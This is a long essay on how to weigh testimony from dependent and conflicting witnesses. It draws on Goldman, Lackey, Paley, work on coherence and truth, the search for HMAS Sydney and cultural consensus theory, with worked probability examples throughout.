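Philosophers have debated how much weight to give people who get their opinions from others. Alvin Goldman considered the problem of a novice who must choose between experts and wonders whether to side with the larger group. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe H. Writing X and Y for the fact that each of them believes it, their combined likelihood ratio is:

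[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first fraction is the likelihood ratio of X's opinion alone. If X is a guru and Y is a blind follower, Y will believe H whenever X does, whether or not H is true. Both probabilities in the second fraction are then 1, so Y's belief adds no evidence, and neither would the beliefs of a thousand more such followers. Y's belief also adds nothing if Y adopts only 40 per cent of X's opinions but is no more likely to adopt the true ones, because the second fraction is then 0.4/0.4, which is still 1.

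When X has already given a report, Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. This can happen if Y investigated the question separately, or if Y studied X's reasons and would probably have noticed a serious flaw. A small group of experts who meet this condition can outweigh a much larger group who do not.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, rejecting the widely held view that a completely dependent opinion adds no support.

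Barnett explains Lackey's argument with an example about cheating in a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer and Beth gives the opposite one, which Chad copies. It seems obvious that Chad's answer should not break the tie, but Lackey thinks this depends on how he copies. If his dependence on Beth is autonomous, he checks her reasoning or at least considers whether she is reliable, and his agreement is additional evidence. If his dependence is non-autonomous, he copies without thinking. Lackey agrees that his answer then adds nothing, but says this is because he is being irrational and so is not Beth's epistemic peer.

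Agreement from someone who has checked an answer is evidence that it is right, but weaker evidence than agreement from someone who solved the problem independently. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so the odds that her answer is correct are 5 to 1. Chad checks her answer. He never changes a correct answer, and he has a 50 per cent chance of finding and correcting a mistake. He is therefore twice as likely to agree with Beth if she is right as if she is wrong, so his agreement raises the odds to 10 to 1, and the probability that she is right rises from 83 per cent to 91 per cent. If Chad had solved the problem independently and was as accurate as Beth, his agreement would have raised it to 96 per cent.

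Barnett disagrees with Lackey about people who copy blindly. If peers are people who are equally likely to be right, Chad is Beth's peer even when he copies all her answers, because he will be right as often as she is. We then need his dependence on her to explain why his answers add no evidence. The chicken example supports this, since the people who use the strut method are all rational and equally accurate, yet how many of them agree does not matter.

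Barnett proposes asking how predictable the agreement was beforehand. If we knew that Chad would agree with Beth whatever she wrote, his agreement cannot support her answer. The same test applies when Chad considers Beth's reliability before copying her. His good opinion of her is evidence in her favour, but it would be equally strong evidence if he had missed the exam. Once we know that he trusts her, seeing him copy her answer gives us no further evidence that it is right.

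Someone who relies on other people's opinions can even be more accurate than any of them. If Dawn asks three independent friends, each right five times in six, and adopts the majority's answer, she will be right about 93 per cent of the time. Her opinion is very useful to someone who doesn't know what her friends said, but it adds nothing for someone who does.

Some kinds of dependence make agreement stronger evidence. If Beth and Chad are each right only five times in six, but their skills are complementary and they are never wrong about the same question, then whenever they agree, they are right. Few pairs of people have weaknesses that never overlap, but an investigator can still benefit from choosing sources that tend to make different mistakes.

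The disagreement about followers is smaller than it first seems. Goldman's formula gives weight to a follower who would have objected to a false claim, and such a follower is much like Lackey's autonomous one. A guru's popularity can also be evidence of reliability if people chose that guru after comparing several. The formula allows for this too, because followers who choose well are more likely to follow someone who is right. The remaining disagreement is largely about how carefully people check the views they adopt, which is a factual question.

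### How well people allow for dependence

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, gave 200 Americans a story about a plane crash that had a 50 per cent chance of being sabotage. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate it, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time when working alone. In one scenario, Bailey accidentally sees Campbell's finished report before writing her own, and in the other she does not. At several stages, participants judged which scenario gave more support for sabotage, or whether the support was equal.

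If both experts report sabotage, their reports are stronger evidence when they are independent. But if only Bailey's report has arrived, it can be more informative when she has read Campbell's, because it then draws on both investigations. If the experts contradict each other, Bailey's opinion can deserve more weight when she knew Campbell's view and still disagreed. In the paper's example, reading Campbell's report halves Bailey's error rate when Campbell is right and doubles it when Campbell is wrong.

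| Reports received so far | Probability of sabotage if Bailey saw Campbell's report | Probability if she did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage | 84% | 80% |
| Both report sabotage | 90% | 94% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell does not | 60% | 50% |

Participants tended to prefer independence even when dependence was better. The researchers judged each answer against the participant's own estimates of how Campbell's report would affect Bailey. By this standard, 46 per cent were right when the experts agreed, but only 34 per cent when Bailey alone had reported and 36 per cent when the experts disagreed, which is about what choosing at random among the three possible answers would have achieved.

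These mistakes may not have mattered much. The typical participant thought Bailey's error rate would fall to 15 per cent if Campbell was right and rise to 36 per cent if Campbell was wrong. With those figures, reading Campbell's report raises the probability of sabotage only from 80 to 81 per cent in the first situation, and from 50 to 52 per cent when the experts disagree. So a general preference for independent reports would have served most of these participants well enough.

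People find hearsay harder to judge. Phillips and Hahn (2025), in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, asked people whether the order of witnesses matters when a report passes through two of them, one more reliable than the other. Only 25 per cent correctly identified the better order, and 49 per cent wrongly thought order made no difference.

Their answer would have been right if each witness were equally accurate about true and false claims, but many witnesses are not. In the petty-cash example, Chris reports 95 per cent of real thefts, Alan reports 15 per cent, and each reports a theft 10 per cent of the time when there was none. Suppose they treat a colleague's report just as they would treat something they had noticed themselves.

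If Chris hears about the cash first and Alan passes the story on, the manager receives a report after 14.75 per cent of thefts and in 10.5 per cent of cases without a theft, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If the order is reversed, the figures are 22.75 and 18.5 per cent, a ratio of 1.2. Alan misses most thefts, so Chris often hears nothing from him and imagines many of the reports that reach the manager.

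Both chains are much weaker evidence than separate reports from Chris and Alan, which have a combined ratio of 14.25. A manager who hears from Alan what Chris supposedly said should ask Chris directly.

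## Agreement on a core claim with conflict over details

If the manager questions Chris and Alan separately, they may agree that someone stole the cash but disagree about the day. At least one of them is wrong about the day. The manager has to decide whether the disagreement makes the theft more doubtful or merely shows that they did not prepare their story together.

### Paley on honest disagreement

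William Paley, an English clergyman, dealt with the same problem in *A View of the Evidences of Christianity* (1794). Critics had argued that the Gospels contradict one another and so deserve little trust. Paley replied in the chapter *The Discrepancies between the Several Gospels* that human testimony usually shows "substantial truth under circumstantial variety". He wrote that lawyers emphasize the inconsistencies between witnesses but often fail to impress the judges. He considered close agreement on small points more worrying, because it suggests "confederacy and fraud".

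Paley took several examples from history. Lord Clarendon wrote that the Marquis of Argyle, a Scottish nobleman, was hanged on the day of his sentence. Four other writers reported that he was condemned on a Saturday and beheaded on the Monday. Yet no reader doubts that he was executed. Philo and Josephus, who lived at about the same time, both describe a Jewish delegation that protested against an order to put a statue of the Roman emperor in the Temple. Philo dates it to the harvest and Josephus to the sowing season, but historians accept that the delegation went. Paley thought readers should treat the Gospels' disagreement about the hour of the crucifixion in the same way.

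Many discrepancies in the Gospels are omissions, which Paley considered an even weaker objection. Josephus leaves important events out of one of his books and reports them in another. The experiments with repeated interviews support Paley here, since most details that witnesses gave in only one of two interviews were correct.

Paley's historical examples prove less than he wanted. They show that true stories often come with conflicting details, but false stories may do so just as often, since rumours and legends also circulate in many versions. To judge how much conflicting details should count against a story, we need to know how often they occur in both true and false stories, and Paley chose only examples in which the main event was not in doubt. He also believed that the Gospel of Mark had probably taken one passage from Matthew, so their agreement on that point adds little evidence.

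### Why agreement among weak witnesses can be strong evidence

The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave a reason to trust the part of a story that witnesses share. In a 1946 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he discussed "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Each report may be weak evidence, and the story may have been improbable to begin with. But a witness who is wrong could have told any of a vast number of false stories, so several such witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one. Lewis compared such agreement to drawing repeatedly from a very large lot of marbles, only one of them white, and getting the white one every time.

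Suppose that several stories are equally probable and exactly one is true. Each witness has a 10 per cent chance of being reliable. A reliable witness tells the true story, and an unreliable one picks a story at random. The table shows the probability that the reported story is true.

| Possible stories | One witness | Two who agree | Three who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 10 | 19% | 33% | 51% |
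| 100 | 11% | 60% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 93% | 99.9% |

With 1,000 stories, a witness tells a given story about 10.1 per cent of the time if it is true and 0.09 per cent of the time if it is false. One report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 112, but the prior odds are only 1 to 999, so the story is still probably false. A second matching report multiplies the odds by 112 again, which makes the story very probably true. It also raises the probability that each witness is reliable from 10 to 92 per cent.

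The argument works only if false reports are scattered across many different stories. Suppose that half of the unreliable witnesses repeat a popular rumour instead of choosing a story at random. A report of the rumour then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, and after two such reports the rumour has a probability of 0.15 per cent.

Lewis also thought that each witness must have at least a little credibility at the start. The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among truly independent witnesses will show that they are telling the truth, even if each report is worthless on its own. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson later proved that this is impossible on the usual definition of independence. A worthless report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the ratios of independent reports are multiplied together, so any number of worthless reports has a combined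 ratio of 1.

The proof depends heavily on that definition of independence. Suppose one of ten people is a thief, and two informers belong to a gang. There is a 10 per cent chance the gang is helping the police, in which case both informers name the thief. Otherwise the gang is protecting the thief, and each informer separately names an innocent person at random. One accusation alone is worthless, because the accused still has a 10 per cent chance of being the thief. But if both informers name the same person, the probability rises to 50 per cent, because two people inventing accusations would rarely choose the same person. The informers have not copied each other, but they are not independent in the usual sense, because they are either both honest or both dishonest. The encyclopedia notes that Lewis used a weaker definition of independence, which allows individually worthless reports to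 support a claim together.

### When worthless reports agree on a detail

The impossibility proofs also do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details, as Duddy shows in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2013; printed in *Synthese* in 2014).

For example, suppose two people say they saw a robber, and people like them say this equally often whether or not there was one. Each also names the colour of the robber's coat, from ten equally likely colours. If there was no robber, they choose the colour at random. If there was, each names the right colour 55 per cent of the time and each of the nine wrong colours 5 per cent of the time.

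A single report of a robber in a red coat doesn't change the probability that there was a robbery. If there was a robber, there is one chance in ten that the coat was red, so the witness would say "red" with probability 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5%, which is 10 per cent. A witness who had seen nobody would say "red" just as often. But if both witnesses say "red", their reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 3.25, which raises the probability of a robbery from 50 to 76 per cent. If they name different colours, the ratio is 0.75 and the probability falls to 43 per cent.

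In this example, the colour of the coat provides all the evidence for the robbery, even if nobody cares what colour it was. Paley would have been suspicious of such agreement. Both views can be right, because the calculation assumes that neither witness copied the other, whereas Paley worried that one had.

### Whether more coherent stories are more likely to be true

Philosophers call a set of statements coherent when the statements fit together well. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, says this could refer either to how fully the statements agree or to how striking their agreement is. Suppose two witnesses to a robbery both say that Steve did it, and two others both say that Steve, Martin or David did it. Each pair agrees completely, but the agreement on Steve is more striking because it is more specific.

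Two formulas express the difference. If A and B are the statements, the degree of agreement is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that at least one is:

agreement = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

A measure proposed by Tomoji Shogenji divides by the two separate probabilities instead:

strikingness = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

With ten equally likely suspects, both pairs of witnesses score 1 for agreement. The pair who name Steve score 10 for strikingness, and the other pair score 3.3.

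Coherence among witnesses' reports is not evidence that they are true if it has the wrong cause. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, imagine a murder inquiry in which one witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but the fit would add nothing if the second and third witnesses had seen only the jacket and guessed the rest. Coherence is also not evidence if the witnesses are known to answer at random, and it is unnecessary if they are known to be infallible.

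Even when witnesses are independent and partly reliable, a more coherent story is not always more probable, partly because specific claims start out less probable than broad ones. In one version of an example in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, two witnesses trying to locate a corpse in Tokyo point to the same house. In another, they point to broad areas that overlap in a large district. The reports of the house are more coherent, but before anyone spoke, the corpse was much more likely to be somewhere in the district than in that house.

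Olsson proved that no informative measure of coherence can guarantee that higher coherence means a higher probability of truth, even when the witnesses are equally reliable. The table of possible stories shows why. When two witnesses who each have a 10 per cent chance of being reliable agree on one of two possible stories, that story is 60 per cent likely to be true, but when they agree on one of ten, it is only 33 per cent likely. If each witness has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, the order reverses, with probabilities of 90 and 93 per cent. Whichever agreement a measure ranks as more coherent, that agreement is less likely to be true at one of these levels of reliability.

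Bovens and Hartmann proved a similar result for stories that are equally probable at the start. Suppose that two stories each have three parts, and a different witness reports each part. In the first story, there is a 10 per cent chance that all three parts are true and a 90 per cent chance that only one is. In the second, there is a 10 per cent chance that all three are true, a 20 per cent chance that two are, and a 70 per cent chance that none is.

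| Likelihood ratio of each report | First story is wholly true | Second story is wholly true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 83% |
| 2 | 31% | 35% |

Reliable witnesses give the first story more support because it can be false only if two of them are wrong, which is unlikely, while a single mistake can make the second story false. If the witnesses are unreliable, two mistakes are not surprising, and the first story loses its advantage. Bovens and Hartmann therefore call one set of statements more coherent than another only if it gains at least as much support at every level of reliability. By this standard, neither story is more coherent.

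These results rule out a general law, but coherence can still be a useful guide. The encyclopedia cites computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which almost all established coherence measures usually scored the more probable set of statements higher. An investigator who prefers the more coherent story will usually be right, provided the witnesses are independent.

### How people judge coherent testimony

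People seem to take coherence into account without training in probability. *Bayesian rationality in evaluating multiple testimonies* (Harris and Hahn, 2009) uses a version of Bayes' rule that separates the effects of prior beliefs, the reliability of the witnesses and the coherence of their reports. When participants judged how believable a set of testimonies was, their answers were sensitive to all three.

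This fits less well with the petty-cash experiments, in which Phillips and colleagues found that people consistently underestimated the value of corroborating reports. The two findings are still compatible, because people can adjust their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough.

People use what someone says to judge how reliable that person is. In *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015), 131 people rated speakers before and after hearing them make a claim, such as a nurse recommending Valium for a severe cough. How the ratings changed depended on whether the claim was expected. In a separate experiment with 91 people, hearing a claim from an unreliable speaker, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, lowered belief in it by an average of 0.7 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Participants treated the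 claim as evidence that it was false, although a speaker who merely guesses gives no reason to think so.

### Three witnesses and ten details

Collins and colleagues describe a simple model of testimony, in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. We can extend it to test Paley's argument. In this example, three witnesses all assert a core claim, H, for instance that a robbery took place. Each has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. They may also report a detail with ten equally likely possibilities, such as the colour of the robber's coat.

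If H is true, a reliable witness always asserts it. The witness gives the right detail 80 per cent of the time and one of the nine wrong details, chosen at random, the other 20 per cent of the time. If H is false, a reliable witness denies it. An unreliable witness asserts H half the time, whether or not it is true, and chooses the detail at random.

If a witness asserts a claim H 75 per cent of the time when it is true and 25 per cent of the time when it is false, the assertion has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of H. If three such independent witnesses assert H without giving details, the combined ratio is 3³, or 27.

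With details, the calculation needs three more probabilities. If H is true, a witness asserts it with the right detail 42.5 per cent of the time and with any particular wrong detail about 3.6 per cent of the time. If H is false, a witness asserts it with any particular detail 2.5 per cent of the time. When all three witnesses give the same detail, there is one chance in ten, if H is true, that this was the right one, so the ratio is:

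(0.1 × 0.425³ + 0.9 × 0.0361³) / 0.025³ ≈ 494

When all three give different details, there are three chances in ten that one of them is right:

(0.3 × 0.425 × 0.0361² + 0.7 × 0.0361³) / 0.025³ ≈ 12.75

Conflict over the detail therefore reduces the support for H from 27 to 12.75, but three witnesses who contradict one another are still much better evidence than one witness. If the probability of H was 50 per cent beforehand, it is now 93 per cent.

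Paley was right that true stories often come with conflicting details. If three witnesses assert the core claim H and it is true, they all give the same detail only 18 per cent of the time, and they all give different details 34 per cent of the time. If H is false, they all give different details 72 per cent of the time. Complete conflict is about twice as likely when H is false, so it counts mildly against H.

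### Copying and shared bias

So far the witnesses have been independent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all three repeat a single story, including its detail. That story asserts H half the time, whether or not H is true. Alternatively, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared bias makes all three assert H, whether or not it is true, while each invents a detail separately. For example, three people who believe a house is haunted might hear a noise at night and all report a ghost, but one describes a child and another an old man.

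The table gives the likelihood ratio for H in each situation.

| Details the witnesses give | Independent | 10% chance of copying | 10% chance of shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| All the same | 494 | 2.4 | 62 |
| Two the same, one different | 48 | 48 | 6.8 |
| All different | 12.75 | 12.75 | 2.4 |

A small chance of copying makes complete agreement much weaker evidence for H. If H were false, three independent witnesses would very rarely give the same detail, so copying becomes the most plausible way for them to agree on a falsehood. The ratio falls from 494 to 2.4, below the ratio of 3 for a single honest witness. Witnesses who give different details cannot have repeated the same story, so the ratio for them remains 12.75. Paley's suspicion of minute agreement is therefore correct in this case.

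If the danger is a shared bias, the order reverses, and agreement on the detail supports H more than conflict does. Biased witnesses who invent details separately seldom invent the same one, so agreement suggests that they saw something real. The likelihood ratio for H is 62 if the details agree and 2.4 if they all differ. If H starts at even odds, hearing all three witnesses assert it raises the probability of bias from 10 to 34 per cent, and learning that their details all differ raises it to 51 per cent.

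When witnesses agree on a core claim but conflict over details, the conflict counts against the objection that they copied one another or conspired. It doesn't rule out a shared bias, which could have led all of them to make the same core claim even if it were false. The same possibility matters when followers of rival religions report similar experiences.

If there is a 10 per cent chance of copying and a 10 per cent chance of bias, partial agreement is the best evidence, because a shared detail makes bias less likely and a conflicting one rules out copying. The ratio is about 6.2 when two witnesses give the same detail and the third gives another, compared with 2.2 when all three agree and 2.3 when all three differ.

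These figures assume that people who copy a story also copy its details. Careful conspirators could agree to contradict one another on minor points, especially if they knew that investigators found this reassuring. Honest people can also change a story while passing it on. In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked people to retell a Native American folk tale called "The War of the Ghosts" over months or years. As Wyoming Public Media's *How Psychology Solved WWII Shipwreck Mystery* explains, the details changed in ways that made more sense to the British participants, both in these retellings and when the story passed from one person to the next. Conflicting details show that witnesses are not reciting the same script, but all their accounts may still go back to one source.

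### When a detail is central

Paley's distinction between substance and circumstance is useful only if we can tell which is which. Sometimes we can tell by logic. Argyle died whether he was hanged or beheaded, so either account supports the core claim that he died. But if one witness says that Steve robbed a shop and another says that John did, they agree that somebody robbed it but disagree about who. Whether the robber's name is a detail then depends on which claim the investigator wants to establish.

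When witnesses conflict over details, it is easy to rescue their story by retreating to a vaguer claim. If they disagree about who the robber was, they may still agree that there was a robbery, or at least some disturbance. Each vaguer claim was more probable before anyone testified, but it is also less useful. An investigator should therefore decide what the core claim is before checking where all the reports agree.

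A conflict over details can also weaken a core claim that is compatible with either version. How much it does so depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the conflict is if the claim is false, divided by how probable it is if the claim is true. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders say that they saw her commit adultery under a tree. Daniel questions them separately, and they name different kinds of tree. The charge doesn't depend on the kind of tree, but the conflict shows that the elders are lying.

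Suppose that honest witnesses would each identify the tree correctly 95 per cent of the time, while liars who had not agreed on a tree would each choose at random from ten kinds. Honest witnesses would contradict each other about 10 per cent of the time, and liars 90 per cent of the time. The conflict then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, so it divides the odds that the elders are telling the truth by about nine. If honest witnesses could identify the tree only 30 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 0.95, and the conflict would barely change the odds.

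Honest people can often disagree about a detail that matters a great deal to the case. In Dallas, the number of shots was important to the investigators, but echoes made the shots easy to miscount, so the conflicting counts are poor evidence against the claim that someone fired on the motorcade. Conflict is much more damaging when it concerns something that nobody present could have missed.

Sometimes a further fact removes a conflict over something central. Olsson retells a detective story by the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield, in which several credible witnesses say they saw a Mr Dunnit commit a murder. Another says he was two hundred miles away at the time, which contradicts the core claim. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the last witness mistook for him, so all the witnesses can be sincere and most of them right.

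Klein and Warfield used the story to argue that a more coherent account can be less probable, because adding a claim about a twin gives the detective one more thing to be wrong about. Olsson replies that the comparison should consider the evidence for each claim. A twin invented only to explain away the alibi would deserve little belief, but the detective has separate evidence that the twin exists.

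### The search for HMAS Sydney

On 19 November 1941 the Australian cruiser HMAS Sydney fought the German raider Kormoran off Western Australia, and both ships sank. All 645 men on the Sydney died, so the only witnesses were about 300 German survivors. About 70 of them told interrogators where the battle had happened, but the positions they gave lay hundreds of miles apart, and one was almost halfway to Antarctica.

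Most Australians concluded that the Germans were lying. According to the Western Australian Museum's *The Cole Inquiry*, theories circulated from December 1941 that the survivors had conspired to tell a false story to avoid war crimes charges. Many later searchers ignored the survivors' reports, and a few relied only on the captain's.

Two psychologists, Kim Kirsner and John Dunn, took the conflicts as evidence of honest mistakes. Kirsner (2015), in *Target definition for shipwreck hunting*, describes how they collected 73 reports of the Kormoran's position from archives in Australia, Britain and the United States. If the crew had rehearsed a false answer, nearly all the reports should have been the same. Instead, a few positions occurred often and many occurred only once or twice, a pattern that also appears when people recall lists of words. The psychologists found a similar pattern in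 the changes Bartlett's participants made to their folk tale.

This was evidence against a rehearsed story, although Kirsner acknowledges that it was not proof. It also did not show that each sailor had observed the position himself. Bob Trotter, a former director of the Finding Sydney Foundation, explains that a warship's position is normally known only on the bridge, so most of the crew must have heard it from someone else. If the officers had spread a false position, ordinary memory errors could have produced much the same pattern. The lifeboats were better evidence. All five had reached or were heading for roughly the same part of the coast when rescuers found them, which would have been unlikely if nobody aboard had known where they were.

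Kirsner and Dunn discarded obvious errors and grouped reports that seemed to be versions of the same statement, rather than simply averaging the 73 positions. They counted eighteen reports of 26°S 111°E, most of them from wireless officers, as a single piece of evidence. Other pieces included a statement that the battle took place 120 nautical miles (about 222 kilometres) from the coast, a partly garbled radio signal, and a calculation from the drift of two life-rafts.

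This left nine constraints, and no point in the ocean satisfied all of them. For each possible position, Dunn calculated how far it would have to move to satisfy each constraint exactly, then averaged the nine distances. The position with the smallest average was 26°04′S 111°02′E. The psychologists weighted all nine constraints equally because they saw no good basis for preferring one to another.

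The constraints agreed partly because of how the psychologists interpreted them. One officer, Wilhelm Bunjes, said that the battle took place 160 nautical miles south-west of North-West Cape, which was much too far north. The psychologists assumed that he meant Cape Cuvier, where the lifeboats seemed to be heading. The radio signal had six possible readings, and they chose the one closest to the position that three other constraints indicated. Such choices can make evidence look more consistent than it is. But the psychologists settled on their estimated location in 2004, four years before anyone found the wreck, so they could not have adjusted the estimate to match the discovery.

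Another set of conflicting reports from the same search turned out to be worthless. From the 1980s onwards, researchers collected more than 90 reports from about 30 people who had lived on the coast. Some Australian officials took these as evidence of a battle near the Abrolhos Islands, nearly 200 nautical miles from the wrecks. But the places described covered more than 20,000 square nautical miles, and fewer than a tenth of the accounts contained any link to the two ships. Some people may have remembered aircraft on practice flights in later years. The survivors had certainly been in the battle and disagreed only about its location, whereas it was doubtful that the people on the coast were describing the battle at all.

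In March 2008 a team led by the shipwreck hunter David Mearns found the Kormoran 2.7 nautical miles from the psychologists' position, and found the Sydney four days later. Kirsner's earlier estimates, which began in 1991, had missed by 7 to 22 nautical miles. The Finding Sydney Foundation had adopted the 2004 position in its plans, but the psychologists deserve only part of the credit. The Western Australian Museum's *Finding HMAS Sydney (II)* explains that Mearns relied heavily on an account of the battle by the Kormoran's captain, Theodor Detmers, who had hidden it in a dictionary by putting faint dots under letters.

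Detmers had also given inconsistent positions. One of them, 26°34′S 111°E, led two historians to place the wreck 42 nautical miles from where it lay. Another historian, Barbara Winter, concluded from the hidden account that these coordinates were the ship's position at noon, and that the battle took place later near 26°S 111°E. That position, which came from a single witness, was only 7 nautical miles from the wreck. But Detmers had probably given it only to the nearest degree, which left about 3,400 square nautical miles to search. Kirsner and Dunn reduced the area to about 400 square nautical miles by combining his battle position with the other survivors' reports.

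## How to find the accurate witnesses

The psychologists who located the Kormoran saw no good basis for trusting some of their evidence more than the rest, and investigators are often in this position. A few accurate reports can outweigh many poor ones, but this helps investigators only if they can tell which reports are accurate. One way to tell is to check witnesses against other evidence, such as a film of the event, how well they could see it, or their past record. Without such evidence, the pattern of agreement among the reports can sometimes show which witnesses know most.

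### Checking witnesses against something else

Physical evidence that settles one disputed point can also help in judging what witnesses say about others. If security footage covers the first minute of a robbery, an investigator can see who described that minute correctly and give those witnesses more weight on what happened off camera.

*Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) describes a formal version of this check, which Roger Cooke designed for panels of experts. Besides the main question, each expert answers several "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know. The method gives more weight to experts whose stated probabilities match how often they are right and whose answers are precise.

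Short tests can mislead. Suppose one witness gets 80 per cent of details right and another gets 60 per cent, and a film is used to check ten details that both described. The weaker witness will do at least as well as the stronger one about 22 per cent of the time. The details on film should also resemble the disputed ones, since witnesses who describe a robber's actions well may be wrong about the robber's clothes.

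Investigators can usually establish where a witness stood, but a good view may improve accuracy less than one would expect. Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues showed each of 30 German students one of two films of the same street quarrel between a man and a woman. One film, shot from a first-floor window, showed the couple clearly and from the front. The other, shot with a camera hidden in a bag, was dark and fuzzy, with passers-by in the way. Students who saw the clear film answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly, and those who saw the poor one 71 per cent. If witnesses answered a single yes-or-no question with those accuracy rates, the likelihood ratios would be about 3.8 and 2.4, so two independent witnesses with the bad view would outweigh one with the good view.

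Confidence can help identify accurate witnesses at a fair first line-up, but it is less dependable when witnesses describe what they saw. *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?*, a British experiment on memory for a seizure, found that witnesses' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

### Learning who knows most from who agrees

Anthropologists face a harder version of this problem because they may not know the right answer to any of their questions. In the Amazon, James Boster led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc, a root crop. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when Boster tested them again. This suggests that they agreed because they knew the plants.

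In 1986, Romney, Weller and Batchelder's *Culture as Consensus* turned this idea into a mathematical method called cultural consensus theory. People who know the answers agree with one another more often than people who are guessing, who agree only by chance. The method can therefore use the pattern of agreement to estimate how much each person knows, and give more weight to people who know more.

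The theory assumes that each question has one right answer, that people answer independently and that all the questions are equally difficult. A person's competence, D, is the probability that they know the answer to a question. If they don't know, they choose at random among L possible answers. The probability that they answer correctly is therefore:

P(correct) = D + (1 − D)/L

Someone with a competence of 0.7 who takes a multiple-choice test with five options will know 70 per cent of the answers and guess another 6 per cent correctly, for a score of 76 per cent.

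Two people will certainly give the same answer if both know it. If at least one of them is guessing, they will match with probability 1/L. If their competences are D₁ and D₂, the probability that they give the same answer is:

P(same answer) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

For true-or-false questions, L is 2, and rearranging the equation gives:

D₁D₂ = 2 × P(same answer) − 1

An investigator can count how often two people agree without knowing who is right. One pair's agreement rate is not enough to work out each person's competence, but three people form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown competences.

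Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess witness a crime and answer 200 true-or-false questions about it. Ruth and Sam agree on 154 answers, Ruth and Tess on 127, and Sam and Tess on 118.

| Pair | Same answer | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Sam | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ruth and Tess | 63.5% | 0.27 |
| Sam and Tess | 59% | 0.18 |

We find the square of Ruth's competence by multiplying the two products that include it and dividing by the one that does not. This gives 0.54 × 0.27 / 0.18 = 0.81, so Ruth's competence is 0.9. The same method gives the other two witnesses' competences.

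| Witness | Competence | Expected to be right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.9 | 95% | 19 |
| Sam | 0.6 | 80% | 4 |
| Tess | 0.3 | 65% | 1.9 |

The last column uses the ratio p/(1−p), so the theory gives each person the weight that would be optimal if their accuracy were known. If Ruth says a statement is true and Sam and Tess both say it is false, the odds are 19 to 7.4 in Ruth's favour. Her answer has a 72 per cent chance of being right, although most of the witnesses reject it and the investigator has checked nothing.

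Real answers never fit the equations exactly, because luck affects people's guesses. The usual solution is to choose the competences that come closest to fitting all the pairs at once.

### Tests with known answers

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 Californian students who had answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The competences they calculated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the correct answers. The weighted answers were right on 39 of the 40 questions.

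They then took only four of these students, two good and two poor.

| Student | Competence from agreement among the four | Competence from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 29 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

With these estimates, the method gave the right answer to 37 of the 40 questions. The students had split two against two on ten questions, and all three mistakes were among those ten. The majority was right on the other 30, so the weights helped mainly by breaking ties. A majority vote that settled ties by tossing a coin would have got about 35 right.

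The method can also show that a group has no common knowledge. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, and their answers fitted the theory well. But when 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the pattern of agreement did not fit a single set of right answers. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines. An investigator could use the same check to test whether witnesses were all describing the same event.

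### Tests with eyewitnesses

A test of this method on eyewitnesses began with the film of the street quarrel. Participants thought their task was to look for a coffee house during a walk through a German city. They then learned that they were witnesses and had to answer 110 yes-or-no questions about the quarrel, such as whether the man wore glasses.

Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues used an extended version of the theory that lets questions differ in difficulty and allows for some people saying "yes" more readily than others when they guess. If g is the probability that a guessing witness says "yes", the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F are:

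H = D + (1 − D)g

F = (1 − D)g

Subtracting one from the other gives D = H − F. The researchers knew what was in the films, so they could calculate each student's true competence this way. It had a correlation of 0.84 with the estimate from agreement alone. In the studies they cite, the average correlation between people's confidence in their answers to such questions and their accuracy ranged from about zero to 0.77.

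The method recovered 83.6 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 80.9 per cent for a simple majority, a difference of only three questions out of 110. The students were all fairly similar, however, and weighting can't achieve much when everyone deserves about the same weight. When the researchers drew smaller groups of four to fifteen witnesses at random, the method beat the majority at every size, and its advantage grew with group size.

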